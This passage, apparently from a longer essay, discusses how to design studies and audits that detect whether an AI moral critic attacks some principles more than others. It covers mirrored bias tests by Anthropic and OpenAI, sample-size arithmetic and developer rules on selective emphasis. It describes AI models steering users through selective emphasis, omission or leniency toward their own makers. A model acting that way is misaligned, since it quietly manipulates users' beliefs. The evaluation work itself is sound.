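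Such a study would need far more people than the 53 in Hong Kong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a critic whose users end up 0.2 standard deviations apart, a small effect by the usual convention, researchers would need about 390 people in each group. To detect a difference of the same size between the critics' influence and the advocates', they would need about 780 in each, or 3,900 across the five groups. That is not much more than the 3,160 people Velez and colleagues followed for eight weeks.

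Participants should rate the principles, the cases they discussed and some they didn't, such as whether an air force may shoot down a hijacked airliner. The new cases would show whether people had changed how they reason or had only remembered an answer. The researchers should also ask participants directly whether the AI favoured a side and what it might have left out. They should repeat the ratings after two weeks and again after several months, because much of the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found later disappeared.

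At the end of the study, everyone who had a one-sided AI should get the counterexamples it left out and then rate the principles again. Participants are owed this anyway, and the new ratings would also distinguish two explanations. If people simply weigh evidence, the two critics' groups should give similar ratings once both have heard all the counterexamples. If they fit each new point to what they have already accepted, as in List's model, the groups' ratings may still differ, and a fair conversation won't fully undo an earlier slanted one. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that telling people about the bias afterwards didn't return their attitudes to where they had been, but that kind of debriefing doesn't give people the arguments they missed.

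## What even-handed criticism would require and how to test for it

The balanced critic in that experiment would raise counterexamples to both S, the principle of saving the most lives, and K, the principle against killing an innocent person. Its builders would have to decide how many to raise against each. If S has more problems than K, raising the same number against both would hide that. The baseline problem is that calling a critic one-sided means comparing it with a fair critic, and people disagree about what a fair critic would do.

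### Three ideas of a fair critic

A fair critic might criticise every view equally, criticise each view in proportion to how weak it is, or criticise whatever the user believes.

Equal criticism is the easiest to check. The critic raises only the organ case against S and only the trolley case against K. But the two cases aren't equally damaging. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon mustn't operate, while Thomson eventually gave up her own verdict on the bystander. A developer who wanted the criticisms to have equal effects would have to hold back the organ case, or search until they found a case just as damaging to K, which isn't obviously fair to K.

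Whether criticism is equal also depends on how the developer counts the views. If a developer lists two versions of S and one of K and criticizes all three equally, S gets two-thirds of the criticism. The outlook that keeps both case judgments but neither principle gets none unless someone lists it.

The bigger danger is false balance, presenting two views as equally well supported when they aren't. Journalists do this when they give a fringe scientist as much airtime as the consensus. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that exactly one of two principles, S and K, is right, and that each flaw counts 3 to 1 against the principle that has it. S has six flaws and K has two. Someone who hears all eight should be almost 99% confident in K. A critic that raises only two flaws in each leaves that person at 50% without saying anything false.

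Ideally, a critic would criticise each moral principle in proportion to its real weaknesses. But if principle S has three times as many flaws as principle K, the critic has to know this before it can decide how much to criticise each. That requires judging which principle is better, and the reason for using an AI as a critic instead of an adviser was to avoid having it make that judgment.

None of the obvious substitutes for that judgment is neutral. The number of published objections reflects what philosophers found interesting. Relying on opinion polls would shield popular views from criticism. The critic's own count of flaws depends on its verdicts about particular cases. A critic whose training inclines it to condemn the bystander won't count the trolley case against K, so it will find fewer flaws in K, criticize K less, and look proportionate by its own count.

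Hardly anyone would want a critic with no moral judgment, though. A critic that offered one objection to "slavery is wrong" and one to "slavery is fine" would be absurd.

Criticising whatever the user believes pushes people away from true beliefs as readily as from false ones. Its apparent advantage is that it treats everyone the same without needing a list or ranking of views. People who believe S hear about the surgeon, and people who believe K hear about the trolley. But this doesn't help with the person in the running example, who believes both.

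A critic with no preference between two principles can still produce a false balance among its users. Suppose 80 people in 100 hold S and 20 hold K, and criticism persuades a quarter of each group to switch. Twenty people leave S and five leave K, so 65 now hold S and 35 hold K. After another round, the average split would be 57.5 to 42.5. With further rounds, it keeps moving towards 50–50, whichever principle is better.

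A reasonable compromise is to use the same procedure for each principle and let the results differ. The critic tries the same number of cases on each, applies the same test for a counterexample and reports how many it finds. To keep the critic's verdicts from influencing the results, the person could judge the cases first, before learning which principle each one tests. If their verdicts contradict S in six cases out of 20 and K in two, the imbalance comes partly from their own beliefs. Whoever writes the 20 cases still has a lot of control over the results, since a set with many surgeon cases will produce more counterexamples to S. But outsiders can read the cases and object to them, which is harder to do with a chatbot's unstated estimate of how weak S is.

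### Safeguards within a conversation

Letting the user choose the target is the simplest safeguard, because it takes away the critic's hidden choice of principle.

But people can choose only from the views they know about, and they may prefer to attack principles they already dislike. Someone who has just taken up K is unlikely to ask what is wrong with it. The critic still decides which objection to raise and how hard to look for one. If it leans towards K, it could raise the organ case when asked to attack S, but only quibble about the word "innocent" when asked to attack K.

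A developer could also require the critic to list every resolution, along with what it costs. After the organ case, the list might begin like this:

| Resolution | Cost |
|---|---|
| Give up S and rely on K | Turning the trolley is wrong too |
| Give up S and rely on neither principle | Nothing yet explains why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not |
| Keep S | The surgeon should operate |
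| Restrict S to cases where nobody's body is the means | Turning the trolley on the looping track becomes hard to defend |

This stops the critic from ending with "so S needs to change". It also makes the critic raise the flaw that a one-sided critic would leave out, because the critic can't describe the first row properly without mentioning the trolley as a drawback of falling back on K.

But the list can't cover every resolution, because a principle can be reworded in endless ways and the combinations multiply. Five unrelated conflicts with three resolutions each have 243 combinations, so the critic has to leave most of them out. The wording of a drawback can also favour one side. The drawback of keeping S could be written as "the surgeon must kill a healthy patient" or "the surgeon must save five people, though one dies".

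Varying the order of cases helps users as a group more than it helps any one user. If a computer randomly chooses whether each user hears the organ case or the trolley case first, no single order can push everyone in the same direction. But each user still hears one case first, and under List's rule that can determine their final view. The effects may not cancel out across users either, because people tend to revise weaker judgments to fit firm ones, such as the organ judgment.

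A person would probably gain more from seeing all four beliefs on one page, with the conflicts marked, before discussing any of them. They could also go through the cases again in the opposite order. If their answer changes, they have learned that their view isn't settled, but if it stays the same, they may only be remembering their first answer.

A person who has heard the organ case can also ask for the best objection to the view they now lean towards. The request takes one sentence, works with any chatbot and doesn't require a second AI with the opposite bias. If the answer is the trolley case, they will know a flaw in each view before they settle on K.

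Offering the best objection to the rival view requires knowing what that view is, and the critic still decides which objection is best. The objection also comes late, when the person may already have given up their original view, and one objection doesn't undo the effect of several.

Finally, the critic can state what it didn't examine, so that the listener can correct for the gaps. A useful statement would name the principle the critic attacked, the number of cases it tried and any principle it left alone. Ordinary software should count the cases, because a model's description of its own search may be wrong.

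Even an accurate statement of what a critique leaves out covers only the gaps the critic knows about. People may also ignore the statement or overreact to it, since experiments on warnings about biased AI have had mixed results. Ending every answer with a generic line such as "other views exist" would give people no reason to adjust.

These safeguards all work within one conversation, so they can't show that a critic faults S more than K across conversations with thousands of people, particularly if nobody at the company intended the imbalance.

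### Mirrored tests

In a mirrored test, the tester makes the same request about two opposed views and compares the answers. The tester can notice that one answer is longer, better argued or more reluctant than the other without knowing which view is right. The best-known recent mirrored tests concern politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes sending six models 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerned Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks included arguing for a position, writing a persuasive essay, evaluating evidence and telling a funny story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and marked a pair down if, for example, one position got three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points.

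| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Newer models have since replaced these, and the comparison was rough even then, because Anthropic gave its own models standing instructions that asked for balance and gave GPT-5 and Gemini none.

The graders also checked whether answers acknowledged opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 did so 46% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 35% of the time, although both scored about 95% for even-handedness. So a model can treat two requests alike and still give a one-sided answer to each. A critic that attacks S for one user and K equally well for another would pass a mirrored test, even though each user would hear criticism of only one principle.

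An AI grader makes thousands of comparisons practical but may miss things. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders doing a similar task agreed with each other in 85%. This is a sign of consistency, as Anthropic says, but two models can consistently overlook the same omission. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader might also pass a critic that answered "What is wrong with K?" with a polite summary of K.

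A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) had described a different kind of test, with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded".

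GPT-5 graded each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one;
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

One-sided coverage is the closest of these forms of bias to selective critique, and it was among the three most common. OpenAI notes that selective evidence can be biased "even when individual facts are correct".

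The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Models stayed close to objective on neutral questions and became moderately biased on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. Even the reference answers that the researchers wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed any sign of political bias. That figure counts every response, including recipes and code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. For a moral critic, the useful figure would be the share of moral conversations in which the critic covered only one side.

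Anthropic and OpenAI used different baselines. Anthropic's test scores models on equal treatment, so a model would lose marks for making a better case for the better-supported side. OpenAI graded answers against its own written standard of objectivity, so someone at the company had to decide what counts as good coverage. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

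### Other ways to find a baseline

Researchers could let users decide what counts as biased. In work described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Relying on users' judgments works for slant that people can see but is less suited to omissions, because a user who has never heard of the trolley case can't notice that it is missing.

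Another approach compares models with each other. *Can frontier AI be impartial about itself?*, a review written by ChatGPT-6.2 and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), describes an audit by Lennart Finke and Stephen Casper. They asked 21 models from seven providers about 206 negative news stories. To test whether a model was lenient toward its own maker, they compared its account of the company's controversies with other models' accounts. Models from four of the seven providers were more lenient toward their own makers.

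The design is clever because nobody has to decide how bad each controversy was. An auditor could use it to find a critic that is much harder on S than other critics are. But it would not detect a bias that every model shares, and philosophers' habit of attacking some principles more than others would probably produce such a bias.

Peterson (2024), in *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, used a test closer to everyday moral conversation. Peterson told models what a user intended to do, such as leave a partner or campaign for a politician, rather than asking for their opinions, and recorded whether the models responded with praise, criticism or neither. In one example, GPT-4o responded to a plan to campaign for Joe Biden with "That's great!" but called campaigning for Donald Trump a significant decision. A moral audit should count such remarks as well as objections.

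Peterson's results also show why an imbalance needs explaining before anyone calls it a bias. When users mentioned news sources, a simple analysis suggested that models were biased against right-leaning ones. But a source's trustworthiness explained the praise and criticism better than its politics did. A critic that attacked S more than K could likewise be responding to a real difference in quality. This is harder to test, because researchers have ratings of how trustworthy newspapers are but no comparable ratings of moral principles.

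Peterson also found a tradeoff. Different models' reactions to everyday ethical choices were very similar, but only because the models praised and criticised users a great deal. A model that doesn't praise or criticise avoids this kind of bias but is no use as a critic.

### What a moral version would need

A moral test would have to include requests that don't name a view. In Anthropic's pairs, the prompt names the view, so the model never has to choose one. But the selective critic does most of its damage when someone asks what is wrong with their moral views in general and the critic chooses which view to attack. Researchers would therefore need one test in which artificial users name S or K and ask for objections. They would need another in which the users say they accept both and ask what is wrong with their views, and the researchers record which principle the critic attacks.

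The test would also need whole conversations. Anthropic graded one reply to one short prompt, which can't show what order a critic raises flaws in, whether it stops after the first, or what it suggests once the user starts to give way. A simulated user could follow a script, giving up S after the organ case in half the conversations and refusing to in the other half. When the user gives up S, a fair critic should be as willing to test the new view as it was to test S.

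Counting objections isn't enough, because a serious objection like the organ case and a quibble each count as one. A better measure could adapt Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test, in which a model has to describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. People who hold S could judge whether the critic had attacked the real S and mentioned the best reply to the objection, and people who hold K could do the same for K. If supporters of S complained far more often than supporters of K, the developer would have reason to investigate, without having to decide which principle is true.

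Supporters aren't neutral judges, and one group may complain more readily than the other. To check, researchers could include criticisms written by philosophers from each side and see which group complains more about those. They could also show the critic's objections to new participants and measure how much each one lowers agreement with the view it targets, as Horne and colleagues did with the organ case. A large gap wouldn't prove unfairness, since the better objection should have a larger effect.

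A political test can usually use two parties as its two sides, but moral outlooks don't come in pairs. Comparing only S with K would miss a critic that was fair between them but harsh towards anyone who accepts neither. The researchers should test many pairs, publish the list so that outsiders can object to it, and repeat the tests when the model changes.

### How many conversations an audit takes

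An auditor can test whether a critic attacks one moral principle, S, more often than another, K. In each conversation, an artificial user accepts both principles and asks for one serious flaw in their views. Half the users mention S first and half mention K first, so that a habit of attacking whichever comes first won't look like a preference. The auditor also varies the wording, then counts how often the critic attacks each principle.

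A critic with no preference would attack S in 50% of conversations. The number of conversations needed to detect a different rate, *p*, is approximately

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real preference. For a critic that attacks S 60% of the time, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39. Dividing by 0.1 and squaring gives about 194 conversations.

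| How often the critic attacks S | Conversations needed | Extra people per million who hear S attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | About 4,900 | 20,000 |
| 55% | 783 | 50,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 100,000 |
| 70% | 47 | 200,000 |

A single user can't detect this bias from their own conversations. If a person has ten such conversations and the critic attacks S in six, they learn almost nothing, because a critic with no preference produces exactly six 21% of the time and a critic that attacks S 60% of the time does so 25% of the time. To detect the bias, they would need 194 conversations, and their own views would have to stay the same throughout, although the conversations are meant to change them.

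A provider could easily run 194 conversations, and an outside auditor with ordinary access to the model could run them in an afternoon. Artificial conversations are more useful than real ones for this test, because in real ones the users' choices also affect what the critic attacks. If more people ask about S, the critic will attack S more often even if it has no preference.

An auditor who tests many pairs of principles needs a stricter threshold for each pair. With 20 pairs and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, a critic with no preferences would set off one false alarm on average. Lowering the chance for each pair to 0.25% solves this but raises the number of conversations to about 371 per pair, or 7,400 altogether, which would still cost little to run.

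The arithmetic doesn't solve the baseline problem. A result of 60% shows that the critic isn't choosing evenly, but a developer could reply that S is the weaker principle. The developer would then have to make that claim in public, where people can dispute it.

This matters more when the model is very consistent. If it always rates S as slightly weaker, it will criticize S in every conversation. Each user gets a defensible answer, but a million people hear the case against S because of a tiny difference. A developer could have the critic choose at random when two flaws are about equally serious, but the developer would then have to decide how close counts as equal.

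A result of 50% doesn't show that the critic is even-handed either, because the critic might raise strong objections to S and weak ones to K. The auditor needs both the count and the ratings of strength.

### Developers' rules on selective emphasis

An audit also needs a rule to enforce. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025) bars a model from ever steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. It lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as one form of such steering, along with psychological manipulation and hiding relevant facts. It also counts "deliberately withholding information" that would materially change the user's understanding as a kind of lying.

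These rules clearly cover a critic told to protect K by never mentioning the trolley. A critic that neglects the trolley because of its training data is harder to catch with them, since it has no agenda in the ordinary sense and isn't deliberately withholding anything.

Another rule in the same document doesn't depend on intent. Where a topic has several perspectives, OpenAI wanted models to give the strongest arguments for each and to divide their attention "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This attempt at a baseline works well for vaccines, but it is much less clear what evidence would support S over K. Without such evidence, the rule divides attention by popularity alone. It also doesn't specify whether a popular principle should get more defence or more criticism.

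OpenAI said its models should generally discuss moral questions such as euthanasia without taking a stance, but should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It also warned against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. So it dealt with the worst cases of false balance by making some moral judgments openly, and left the models to handle the rest.

The protection is weaker outside OpenAI's own products. Objectivity is a default, and a company that builds an app on an OpenAI model can override it. In one of the document's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A developer could apparently also instruct the model to act as a critic that only attacks S, although some kinds of intentional deception would break OpenAI's usage policies. OpenAI's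 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a firmer commitment for ChatGPT itself, that the company will never intentionally use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity.

*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 rewrite, honesty and transparency now include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A broad reading of that would require a critic that had looked only at S to admit it. Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the spec and found them philosophically and practically similar.

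Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and values the company wants Claude to have, relies more on judgment and less on rules. The January 2026 version treats selective emphasis as a way of deceiving people, even when every statement is technically true. On political topics, Anthropic also asks Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus", a standard that would cover S and K. Companies that build on Claude, like those that build on OpenAI's models, don't have to follow these standards for political topics.

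Some of Anthropic's training conflicts with the role of critic. One of the character traits it has trained into Claude since early 2024 is that, on topics that might involve bias, Claude's role is "to inform, not to guide personal development or challenge existing beliefs". A Socratic assistant is meant to challenge them. A model with this trait might criticise a principle only when asked. The user's choice of what to have criticised would then matter more, and people who never ask would get no criticism.

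OpenAI checks whether its models follow the Model Spec with a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the rules as possible, using a few examples for each. A few examples can reveal a model that refuses to criticise K, but not one that attacks S in 60% of conversations. To enforce a ban on selective emphasis, a company has to run the same request hundreds of times and count how often the model attacks S.
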